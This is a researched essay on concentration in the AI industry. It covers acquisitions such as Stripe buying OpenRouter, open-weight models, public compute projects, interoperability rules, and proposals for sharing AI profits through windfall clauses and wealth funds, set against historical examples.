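Stripe, an online payments company, agreed to buy OpenRouter on August 19 and announced on November 10 that it had completed the purchase, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援* (2026). Neither company disclosed the price, but press reports of it ranged from more than $7 billion to more than $8 billion. Investors had valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion in May.

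OpenRouter's revenue was running at about $50 million a year in March. If that was 5% of what customers spent through it, their spending was roughly $1 billion a year, on open and closed models together. Stripe therefore paid far more than the current business justifies. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* attributes Stripe's interest to OpenRouter's role as a "strategic control point" where businesses find, choose, measure and pay for AI models.

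A router can affect competition when customers let it choose for them. Few customers would notice if it sent one host slightly more requests than price and speed justified. OpenRouter (2026) promised to keep offering every model on equal terms and to choose whatever was best for the customer. Stripe has less reason than Nvidia to break such a promise, because it sells neither chips nor models.

Stripe's advantage could instead come from combining services. It already collects payments for most companies that build with AI, and says it now wants to help them manage both their revenue and their AI costs. A start-up that uses Stripe for both would depend on one company to collect its income and supply its models. But the start-up could still buy directly from a host, usually with small changes to its code. This makes it hard to charge high prices for routing, and Semafor's *Stripe agrees to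 acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (2026) suggests routing may itself become a commodity.

### Who signed the letter on open weights

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter Huang helped write in July, also reflects Nvidia's business interest in open models. It had 25 signatories at first and more than 270 by August 3. Most of the well-known companies that had signed by then stand to gain from cheap, widely available models.

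| Main business | Some of the signatories | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, Dell; later AMD and Intel | More buyers for their hardware |
| Clouds and hosting | Microsoft; later Amazon, CoreWeave, Together AI and Fireworks AI | Rent and hosting fees |
| Applications | Box, Replit, ServiceNow, Perplexity | Cheaper models to build on |
| Open models | Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI | Freedom to publish their work |
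| Closed models | Later Google and OpenAI | Less obvious |

Google also sells cloud computing and designs chips, so it can earn money from open models as well as closed ones. OpenAI has released open-weight models too, but earns its money mainly from closed ones. Both companies gave up little by signing the letter, because it did not commit anyone to publish a model.

Anthropic, Apple, Oracle and Salesforce were not on the list of signatories as of August 3, but a missing signature doesn't prove opposition. Oracle, for example, rents out AI chips and should gain from open models much as CoreWeave does. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a clearer objection. He argues that a developer can't recall or update dangerous weights after releasing them, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Anthropic also earns its money from closed models, so its safety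 argument matches its business interest, as most signatories' arguments match theirs.

The signatories asked the government for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for shared data and testing tools. They also asked it not to restrict open models prematurely, and argued that open weights increase competition in clouds, chips and applications. But they asked for nothing that would limit the power of companies that already lead those markets. Six weeks later, Huang cited the letter when he announced that Nvidia would buy Hugging Face.

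Widder and colleagues described something similar in 2023, arguing that powerful companies used talk of openness to strengthen their position as governments considered regulation. That doesn't make the letter wrong, because a ban on open weights would have hurt small companies and universities as well as Nvidia, and removed an alternative to the closed services.

### Lower prices and the choice of host

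Customers have gained a great deal from falling AI prices. The price of the cheapest model roughly as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, according to Mozilla. Better chips and training methods account for some of this drop, and competition among hosts probably does too.

The evidence on closed developers' profits is weaker. Axios expects open models to put pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's margins as AI becomes more like a commodity. Anthropic has since cut the price of its top Fable model by 20%, but it also competes with closed models from OpenAI and Google, and its share of American business spending has grown. Open models may limit what closed developers can charge for simple work while still letting them charge much more for the hardest tasks.

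Being able to switch hosts matters most when a price goes up. On August 16 DeepSeek raised its price for output tokens to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level, which Mozilla calls the first list-price rise for an open model. Customers of a closed model would have had to pay or adapt their software to a different model. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so its customers could look for another host that ran the same model for less. They might not have found one if DeepSeek had been charging less than other hosts' costs. But DeepSeek could not charge much more than those costs for long without losing business.

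The same competition doesn't extend to chips. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in its latest quarter, up from 73.4% a year earlier. Hosts can cut prices by accepting lower profits and using their chips more efficiently, but they can't charge less than their computing costs for long, and those costs include Nvidia's margin. As long as its chips are scarce, Nvidia has little reason to lower its prices.

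### Which layers become less concentrated

Open models have made the model layer less concentrated by some measures but not by others. Customers can choose among many capable models, and developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai have won users that they probably could not have won with closed ones. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received an even larger combined share of American businesses' spending on models in 2026 than in 2025. So far, open models have done more to let customers switch away from the leading developers than to take revenue from them.

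Hosting has also become less concentrated, and there are signs that chip buying has too. Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data center products to the largest cloud companies in its latest quarter and $47.5 billion to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to the smaller buyers had almost tripled in a year, raising their share from about 31% to 44%. Open models don't account for all of this shift, because some of these AI clouds rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures also exclude the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves.

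The chip market remains highly concentrated, and open models do little to change that directly. They may even help Nvidia by giving it many small customers in place of a few very large ones that can design their own chips. Small customers have less power to bargain over price or delivery.

Larger companies are buying the distributors of open models. OpenRouter was independent until November, and Nvidia is buying Hugging Face. Both are easier to leave than an app store, so owning them gives a company less power than Google has over Android phones. But Nvidia is also buying influence over the companies that make models. It had invested nearly $50 billion in AI labs by August, according to Fortune (2026), and by October it was discussing a takeover of Reflection or a larger investment in it. If Nvidia completed the Hugging Face purchase and took over Reflection, it would own the main site where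 people download open models and a leading American developer of them, while also making the chips that most of them run on.

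## Public compute, compulsory licensing and interoperability

Open models have done little to weaken the companies that own chips, clouds and routes to customers. A government can try to weaken them directly, by providing computing power itself or by stopping them from using theirs to shut out rivals. The American telephone industry is a well-measured example of what happens when a government opens a technology without doing either.

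### The Bell decree

In the 1950s, the Bell System was a group of companies under AT&T. Bell Labs did the research, Western Electric made the equipment, and local operating companies bought that equipment and ran the telephone service. The operating companies owned or controlled 98% of the country's long-distance facilities and 85% of its local ones, and Western Electric made more than 90% of its telecommunications equipment.

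In 1949, the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, split Western Electric into three competing companies, and make AT&T buy equipment through competitive bidding. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against a breakup. The consent decree that settled the case in January 1956 left the Bell System whole, but required Bell to license its 7,820 existing patents for free and later ones at reasonable rates, and to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

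Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used citations to measure how much inventors built on the free patents. A new patent has to cite the older ones it builds on, even if they are free to use, so citations give a rough count of later inventions. The study used Bell patents published before 1949, when Bell could not yet have been responding to the lawsuit. It compared 4,533 of them with 70,180 patents from other companies, matched by year, technical field and number of citations received up to 1949.

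Bell's patents and the comparison patents gained citations at almost the same rate from 1949 to 1954. Bell's patents began gaining citations faster in 1955, after Bell had offered to license them as part of a settlement. The difference disappeared around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Between those years, each Bell patent received about 0.135 citations a year from other companies, 17% more than the 0.115 expected without the decree. If the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents, that amounts to nearly 1,000 extra citations.

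Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70% of the increase. Their citations rose by 32%, while citations by everyone else rose by about 6%, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no change. Four large companies, including General Electric and RCA, already had access to Bell's patents through earlier agreements and did not cite those patents more after the decree. This makes it less likely that the increase simply reflected inventors' growing interest in Bell's fields.

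Later inventions did not increase in telephone equipment, the industry targeted by the lawsuit, even though 42% of the patents were in that field. Competitors could now legally build telephones from Bell's designs, but the operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A witness told Congress that it was "a useless thing to be permitted to manufacture under patent" without a market to sell in. In the version of their study published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues again found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. The market for telephone equipment opened to competitors only after a second lawsuit led to the breakup of the Bell System in the 1980s.

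Free patents therefore helped outsiders where Bell only supplied technology, but not where it was also the main customer. The success outside telecommunications may also be partly due to the decree's ban on Bell entering those markets, since a small electronics company that used Bell's patents knew that Bell couldn't enter its market. The study can't separate the effect of this ban from that of the free licenses.

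Citations also measure invention, not sales or bargaining power, so they don't show how many of the small companies became lasting competitors. Some certainly did, and Intel co-founder Gordon Moore credited the 1949 lawsuit and Bell's liberal licensing with helping to start the independent semiconductor industry.

An open-weight model is similar to a Bell patent that anyone can use for free. A hospital can build on the model without asking anyone, because the developer doesn't control the hospital's access to patients. But a start-up with a better phone assistant still needs access to phones, much as Amazon's fork of Android needed manufacturers willing to install it.

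### Public compute in the United States

Public compute gives researchers and small companies time on machines they could not afford. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. NSF and its partners choose projects and give them time on computers that government laboratories, universities and companies already run.

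CSET estimated that the NAIRR pilot's first machines were equivalent to about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Almost 88% of this capacity came from one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close that October. The other machines were equivalent to only about 600 H100s. The largest private AI data center in September 2024, Colossus 1 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 100,000, according to Epoch AI. In theory, the computing time that NAIRR had given out by mid-2024 could have trained a model like GPT-3.5 once, but many projects shared it.

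*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the NAIRR pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. Government Executive (2026) reports that NSF is now making NAIRR permanent. NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for a coordinating center led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. That $7 million a year pays for a shared website, training and user support, so the computing power still has to come from elsewhere.

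Some public compute comes from companies. NAIRR had 28 private contributors after two years, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, and its partners include Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The cloud company Voltage Park promised NSF a million hours on H100 chips. That is about the same as running 114 chips for a year, or Meta's Prometheus data center for 80 minutes at its May 2026 size. Donated time is useful to a university laboratory, but the donor can choose not to renew it.

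### AI factories and gigafactories in Europe

European governments own more of their machines. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership between the EU and participating countries, has installed 12 supercomputers. It is also setting up 19 "AI factories", which offer computing time, data and technical help. In January 2026 the working machines had 30,324 GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work, and 27,104 more were coming soon, according to a presentation by EuroHPC JU (2026). Many of the installed chips are older and slower than an H100. The European Commission (2026) expects the largest AI factories to have about 25,000 advanced chips each.

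EuroHPC decides who gets time on its supercomputers. According to the OECD, start-ups and small companies can use them free for innovation projects, while larger companies usually pay. By January, EuroHPC had awarded time to 2,334 projects, many of them in fields such as climate science. One recipient, the Latvian company Tilde, used the LUMI supercomputer in Finland to train TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages.

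Universities and research institutes play a large part in running the factories. The think tank interface examined 13 of them and found that 11 had a research or academic partner. It warns that the factories may not attract the start-ups the EU hopes for with so little industry involvement.

Companies will have a larger role in the planned gigafactories. Groups of companies, investors and public bodies will build and run up to seven of them, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The EU and national governments will buy computing time, and they expect this guaranteed demand to attract more than €20 billion in private investment. According to a policy brief from interface, some people expect commercial demand to follow supply, while critics doubt that European companies want this much public capacity.

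Slides on the Polish government site gov.pl give minimum sizes, though they are marked as not legally binding. Four sites would eventually have the equivalent of at least 75,000 H100s each, and three others at least 100,000 each. These minimums total 600,000, less than the 760,000 that Epoch AI estimated Prometheus alone had in May 2026. Private sites have kept growing since. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest in November, which Amazon built for Anthropic, could draw more electricity than San Diego uses on average.

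The gigafactories will not be operating soon either. EuroHPC planned to choose the winning bids in early 2027 and have the gigafactories running within 18 months, but it has since extended the November deadline for bids, and its call for tenders now lists dates in December and February.

Public compute may help governments favor national champions. A group that wins a gigafactory contract gets a guaranteed customer, which its competitors don't have. NAIRR largely avoids this by giving small amounts of compute to many teams, but then no team gets enough to train a large model. South Korea instead picked five teams in August 2025 to build national AI models and planned to eliminate them in stages until two remained. A government could limit the winners' advantage by requiring them to publish what they train or to rent out capacity to everyone on equal terms, but it would still decide who gets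 to train large models.

Another objection is that public projects buy from the same chipmakers as everyone else. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories, according to CDE Almería, a European documentation center in Spain. At its current margin, Nvidia would make about €750 million in gross profit on a €1 billion chip order. In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), the European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI companies, asked the EU to protect Europe's independence when it chooses the winners.

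This objection is right about the money, and public compute does little to reduce concentration in the chip market. But owning chips gives a public center more independence than renting them. Once Nvidia has sold chips to the center, the center decides who uses them and for what. If the center only rents time from a cloud company, the company can raise the price or end the contract.

### Apertus, a public model

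A team mainly from the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained a complete model on the centre's public supercomputer, Alps. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Alps has about 10,750 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. The universities' joint Swiss AI Initiative had a large block of time on it, so researchers decided how to use the machine without needing a company's permission.

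Apertus's developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English. They excluded text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even if it had been collected before the owners opted out. Training the larger model took about 6 million chip-hours on up to 4,096 chips. Prometheus, at its May 2026 size, could provide that many chip-hours in about eight hours, although a real training run could not be divided so neatly across its chips.

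The table compares each public project with the largest private data center at around the same time, using Epoch AI's estimates.

| Public project | Capacity | Who decides on access | What it has produced | Largest private site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, 2024 | About 5,000 H100 equivalents | NSF and its partners | Support for about 900 teams and educators by mid-2026 | 20 times as large |
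| EuroHPC machines, January 2026 | 30,324 GPUs, many of them older | EuroHPC | Computing time for 2,334 projects | More than 15 times as large as all of them together |
| Alps, September 2025 | About 10,750 H100 equivalents | The Swiss center and universities | Apertus, among other research | 28 times as large |
| One large gigafactory, planned | At least 100,000 H100 equivalents | Its operators, and governments for the time they buy | Nothing yet | 37 times as large, if Meta's Hyperion opens on schedule in 2028 |

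Apertus is far behind the best models, but its data and training code are public, so another group with enough compute could correct and continue the work without its Swiss developers. The project still relied on Nvidia for chips, and it distributes the model through Hugging Face, which Nvidia is buying. Neither dependence lets Nvidia withdraw the copies people already have.

### A research commons

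Konwinski, who co-founded the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, proposes a research commons closer in size to a leading AI company. It would bring together scientists from many institutions and give them frontier-scale compute, access to the best models and support staff. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. Researchers could work at the frontier without joining a private lab, and start-ups could build on their discoveries.

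Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and admits that even a well-funded commons "will not match the budgets of the largest private AI labs." But he thinks scarcity could push researchers toward new designs and safety techniques that richer labs overlook. DeepSeek's success with fewer chips than its American competitors gives this some support.

A compute commons would probably help independent research more than competition. Scientists could test a private company's safety claims or publish a useful method without matching its budget. But a commons could not reliably supply a replacement for the best closed model. It also needs rules for sharing its machines, which Konwinski does not set out. If a few donors or senior scientists decided who could use them, researchers would still need somebody's permission to work at the frontier.

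### Training across many owners' machines

Distributed training could in theory let people combine machines they already own, without a large data center. In the simplest standard method, each machine has a copy of the model and trains on different text. After each step, the machines average their corrections to the model, called gradients, and all apply the same update. For a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, each machine must send about 20 GB of gradients per step. This takes 0.4 seconds on a 400-gigabit-per-second data center link, but almost 27 minutes on a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

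DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes these exchanges much rarer. Each site trains its own copy for, say, 500 steps, then sends only the total change in its weights. A shared program averages the changes and sends each site new weights to start from. The 27 minutes, spread over 500 steps, comes to about 3 seconds per step. Later methods also compress the changes, for instance by sending only the largest ones.

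Communication still limits the size of the model. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 44 hours for one uncompressed exchange on the same connection. Waiting longer between exchanges makes each average less useful, because the copies diverge in the meantime. Each additional site also helps less, because the sites end up making similar corrections.

Memory is another limit. Training typically needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so training a full copy of a 72-billion-parameter model takes more than 1,100 GB. A participant would need an expensive server rather than a home computer. Sites can split the model among themselves, but then they must exchange data during every training step.

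In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on computers across three continents. Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens of training text, was the largest distributed run when its developers described it in March 2026. Anyone with suitable hardware could join that run without approval. By a common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The larger of Switzerland's public Apertus models took about 6.3 × 10²⁴, or 13 times as many.

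Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs, but that their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about five years, but it would be difficult to find enough owners of powerful servers willing to take part.

Distributed training makes it harder for one data center owner to stop a project. But whoever writes the shared program and chooses the data still has a lot of control over the model, and participants need to buy or rent chips. Large companies can also use these methods to link their own data centers over private cables that are much faster than ordinary internet connections.

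### Duties to connect and to release data

Bell continued to dominate telephone equipment partly because nobody required it to connect other companies' telephones. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes such duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms are so large that other businesses need them to reach customers. The first six gatekeepers, including Apple, Google and Meta, have had to comply with the main duties since March 2024.

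Gatekeepers must give users free, continuous access to their data and let them transfer it to another service. Apple and Google must let other companies' devices and apps work with phone features on the same terms as their own. WhatsApp and Messenger must connect with smaller messaging services that request it. Chat users had no such protection when Google dropped the open XMPP standard.

The messaging duty has had little effect so far, and a right to connect does little for competition if the strongest challengers have good reasons not to use it. WhatsApp announced its first two connections, with the small services BirdyChat and Haiket, in November 2025, 20 months after the duty took effect. Better-known alternatives such as Signal and Threema did not want to connect, partly because they feared weakening their users' privacy.

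The DMA's rules on defaults have had a clearer effect. Apple and Google must show users a screen for choosing a browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reported that daily use of Firefox on iPhones then roughly doubled in Germany and France. Firefox started from a small base, so this doesn't mean that Apple's Safari lost much of its share. But it suggests that some people had been using Safari only because it came with the phone.

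Gatekeepers can also comply with such a rule but set terms that discourage others from using what it allows. The DMA required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones, but Apple set the fees and technical conditions. The software company MacPaw closed its iPhone store, Setapp Mobile, in February 2026 and blamed complex business terms that kept changing.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) can cover virtual assistants and cloud services, but the first list of gatekeeper platforms included neither. The DMA can still affect AI through its rules for phones and search. In January 2026 the European Commission began specifying how Google must give competing AI services the same access to Android features as Gemini. It also began examining whether chatbot makers should get access to Google's search data, as some of them can under the US ruling on Google search.

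Regulators have used ordinary competition law too. Meta announced in 2025 that it would bar general-purpose AI chatbots from WhatsApp's tools for businesses, while its own assistant stayed in the app. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban that December. As with Bell's telephones, even a company with an excellent chatbot could have been unable to reach customers on the network.

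In November 2025, the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers. A separate EU law, the Data Act, already requires cloud companies to help customers leave and bans switching fees from January 2027. The need for such rules is clear in Britain, where the competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers changed providers each year. Fees are only one reason for this, and banning them does not reduce the cost of rewriting software for another cloud.

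## Democratizing profits: whether a share of the money brings control

AI companies could give the public part of what they earn while keeping all their chips, models and customers. How much control this gives people depends on whether they receive income, ownership or votes. Income could be a yearly check. Ownership is a claim on a company's assets and future profits. Votes let people choose directors or block decisions.

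Income, shares and votes can each come without the others. A government can tax AI companies and send everyone a check, which gives people income but no shares. When Snap, the maker of Snapchat, went public in 2017, it sold shares that had no votes and paid no dividend. In Germany, employees elect up to half of the supervisory board at companies with more than 2,000 workers, whether or not they own any shares. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but casts about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each.

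### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (2019) and a longer 2020 report, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI firms sign a promise to give away part of any enormous profits they later make. The promise costs a firm little at first because profits that large would require an economically transformative breakthrough in AI. A firm that already had them would be much less willing to sign.

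The trigger is a share of world output, so it rises with inflation and economic growth. The 2020 report illustrates the idea with brackets like those of an income tax.

| Part of the firm's yearly profit, as a share of world output | Share of that part the firm donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a firm makes a profit of $2.4 trillion, or 2% of it. The firm owes nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% of the next $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion), and 20% of the remaining $1.2 trillion ($240 billion). It pays about $251 billion in total, or roughly $30 for every person in the world, and keeps almost 90% of its profit.

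Today's companies would owe very little under these brackets. Nvidia is earning gross profit at an annual rate of about $350 billion. Even if it had no other costs, it would owe only about $2.3 billion.

The donations would go to a body called the Distributor. Seger and colleagues explain that it would look for the projects that most improve people's welfare, and could make grants to charities, build infrastructure or give money to governments. In the example, it would hand out more each year than the roughly $210 billion that rich countries gave in official aid in 2024. Whoever appointed its directors would therefore have a lot of power, and the people it helped would have no vote in either the Distributor or the firm.

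The firm could also reduce what it owes by spending more on research, which lowers its reported profit. And someone would have to enforce the contract against a company that earns 2% of world output.

### Taxes and public wealth funds

A tax does not depend on a company's promise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a universal basic income. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that he also suggested universal capital accounts. A basic income would give people money but no shares, and a later legislature could reduce it.

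A public wealth fund owns shares for the public. Senator Bernie Sanders published the most ambitious American plan that month. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales. *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* justifies the tax on the grounds that companies trained their models on billions of books, videos and other human works.

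The fund could pay out 5% of its average market value each year. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Sanders's office, gives the fund's expected size as $7 trillion, so the annual payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. But the bill would forbid the fund to sell shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends. If the fund owned half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. Sanders admitted that many of them do not make a profit.

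The fund might own less than half. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, which opposes the bill, points out that companies would have to pay the tax with newly issued shares. If a company with 100 shares issued 50 more, the government would own 50 of 150, or a third. The government would need 100 new shares to own half. A third of the votes would make the government very influential at most companies, but other shareholders could still outvote it.

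Sanders wants the votes as much as the money. The fund's managers would use the votes to block decisions that hurt the public, such as ones that could cause widespread job losses. The president would appoint the seven managers, and the Senate would confirm them. This would make the companies more answerable to voters, but a president with a friendly Senate could gain influence over every leading AI company at once. The president also leads the government that regulates these companies and can order them to suspend a model, as it did with Fable 5.

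The companies have proposed something much smaller. Earlier in the year, OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that by July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea that each leading AI company should give the government 5% of its equity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the offer at 1 to 5% and reports that talks with the White House had lasted more than a year. A 5% stake would pay each American about $100 a year on the assumptions behind Sanders's estimate, but it would almost never decide a shareholder vote.

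President Trump also likes the idea of a public stake and told reporters it would give people "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In Britain, MP Liam Byrne has proposed a National AI Dividend Fund that would help pay for AI infrastructure and share the returns (Byrne 2026, *A Piece of the Machine*).

A government that owns part of a company gains when the company's value rises, so it may hesitate to regulate the company or break it up. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. Sanders's bill would ban using the fund for bailouts, which addresses only part of this concern. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply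 that critics overlook the civic benefits of government stakes. Those benefits probably depend on what the government can do with its shares, and a 5% stake without special rights would give it little power.

### Open Global Investment

An American fund would not benefit people in other countries. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that corporations develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and that people and governments worldwide be able to buy shares in those corporations. The plan also includes stronger corporate governance, protection against expropriation, a government framework for responsible development and, where feasible, international agreements.

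Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo," or at least something the status quo partly resembles. He offers it as an alternative to a Manhattan Project for AI or a new international organization. It has the advantage of relying on property rights that courts and investors already understand, while a new global institution would need new rules that powerful countries might not obey. *Open Global Investment*, a summary and critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that the plan could involve one company or several, most likely in the United States.

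A right to buy shares is worth most to people with money. The *World Inequality Report* (2022) estimates that the poorer half of the world's adults own about 2% of its wealth. If everyone bought AI shares in proportion to their wealth, that half would get about 2% of the dividends and at most 2% of the votes. A government could buy shares for its citizens, but poor countries could still afford fewer than rich ones.

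Foreign shareholders would also have little protection against the government of the country where the company is based. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5, a Brazilian who owned Anthropic shares would have lost access to the model along with everyone else. Protection against expropriation would have protected their investment but not their access.

### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

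OpenAI already has a large charitable shareholder. When it restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

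By the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation had $167 billion, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. It was the largest American charity by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025, and in March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, valued the Foundation's stake at roughly $200 billion in September, so $1 billion is about 0.5% of it. The Foundation is not legally a private foundation. If it were, it would have to pay out about 5%, or $10 billion.

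Some critics think the nonprofit should have received more. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that a deal at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with over half the shares.

The nonprofit also gave up something close to a Windfall Clause. Starting in 2019, OpenAI capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first round, and promised everything above the cap to the nonprofit. The restructuring removed this cap while OpenAI was still losing money. The Foundation now shares in ordinary growth, which may be worth more if OpenAI does moderately well, but it no longer gets everything above the cap if OpenAI becomes enormously profitable. The security of a promise made in advance therefore depends on the rules for changing it.

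The Foundation controls OpenAI through a separate Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). That power doesn't depend on the Foundation's 26% stake, so it could apparently sell most of those shares and still choose the directors. Its board could also give up the Class N stock and keep the money. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which makes the Foundation a weaker check than its legal powers suggest. The public is supposed to benefit from the Foundation but elects none of its directors.

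### Alaska's dividend and Norway's fund

Alaska has paid its residents a share of oil wealth for more than four decades. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain mineral revenues into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state sent out the first dividend, $1,000 per person, in 1982. The dividend became so popular that when officials asked voters in 1999 whether to spend some of the fund's earnings on government, about 83% said no.

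But the constitution protects the money in the fund, not the dividend. After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 dividend money, which cut each payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto in 2017 and ruled that the legislature has to approve the dividend each year, like other spending. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982, when $1,000 bought more than three times as much.

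Alaskans have no shares in the Alaska Permanent Fund that they can sell or vote. They have influence because they elect the politicians who set the dividend. Someone in another country who received money from a Windfall Clause would not have even this electoral influence.

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global pays no dividends to individuals. It invests about $2 trillion of oil wealth outside Norway and owns roughly 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Under a rule adopted in 2001, the government should spend only the fund's expected return over time, currently estimated at 3% a year. Parliament decides how to spend that money as part of the budget. The finance ministry sets the fund's investment rules and takes important changes to parliament, while the central bank manages the investments.

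The fund may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any listed company, so it has little control over any one of them. In November 2025 it used its stake of about 1% in Tesla to vote against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion. Shareholders approved the package with more than 75% of the vote.

Norway's dependence on its investments may even limit how it uses them. The same month, parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions and ordered a review of the rules, after the finance minister warned that they could force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies, which had produced much of its return. A public that relies on AI profits for pensions or dividends might also be reluctant to act against AI companies.

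Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind the Norwegian and Alaskan funds. For example, an AI company, unlike an oil field, can move its profits, its staff and some of its computing work abroad. For this reason, Sanders's bill includes rules against moving offshore. Norway already had a stable democracy when it found oil, so its success does not show that a fund can create accountable government.

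### Russia's vouchers

In October 1992 the Russian government began giving every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles. People could exchange it for shares in state companies, put it into an investment fund, or sell it. More than 140 million people collected one. By the time the program ended in mid-1994, it had privatized roughly 15,000 medium and large companies. In most of them, workers and managers used an option that let them buy 51% of the shares.

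Many people sold quickly. Prices rose about 2,500% in 1992, wiping out most families' savings, so they needed cash for food more than a future dividend. Few could judge which companies were any good, and small shareholders had little protection against managers who stole the profits. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, economists who worked on the program, calculated that prices at the voucher auctions implied a total value of less than $12 billion for all of Russian industry.

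Such shares tend to end up with a few owners. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 workers each own one share in a factory that would be worth $1 million if someone ran it honestly. They expect the manager to steal most of the profits, so each share is worth $200 to its owner instead of $1,000. One worker's vote can't change this, but someone who buys 501 shares can replace the manager or take the profits in the manager's place. If that buyer offers $300 per share, each worker does better by selling, and the buyer gets control of the factory for about $150,000.

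Factory managers had further advantages. They knew what the company was worth, could borrow its money to buy shares, and could threaten workers who sold to outsiders. Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky (2005) found that by 2003, 22 private owners controlled about 40% of sales in a large sample of Russian industry.

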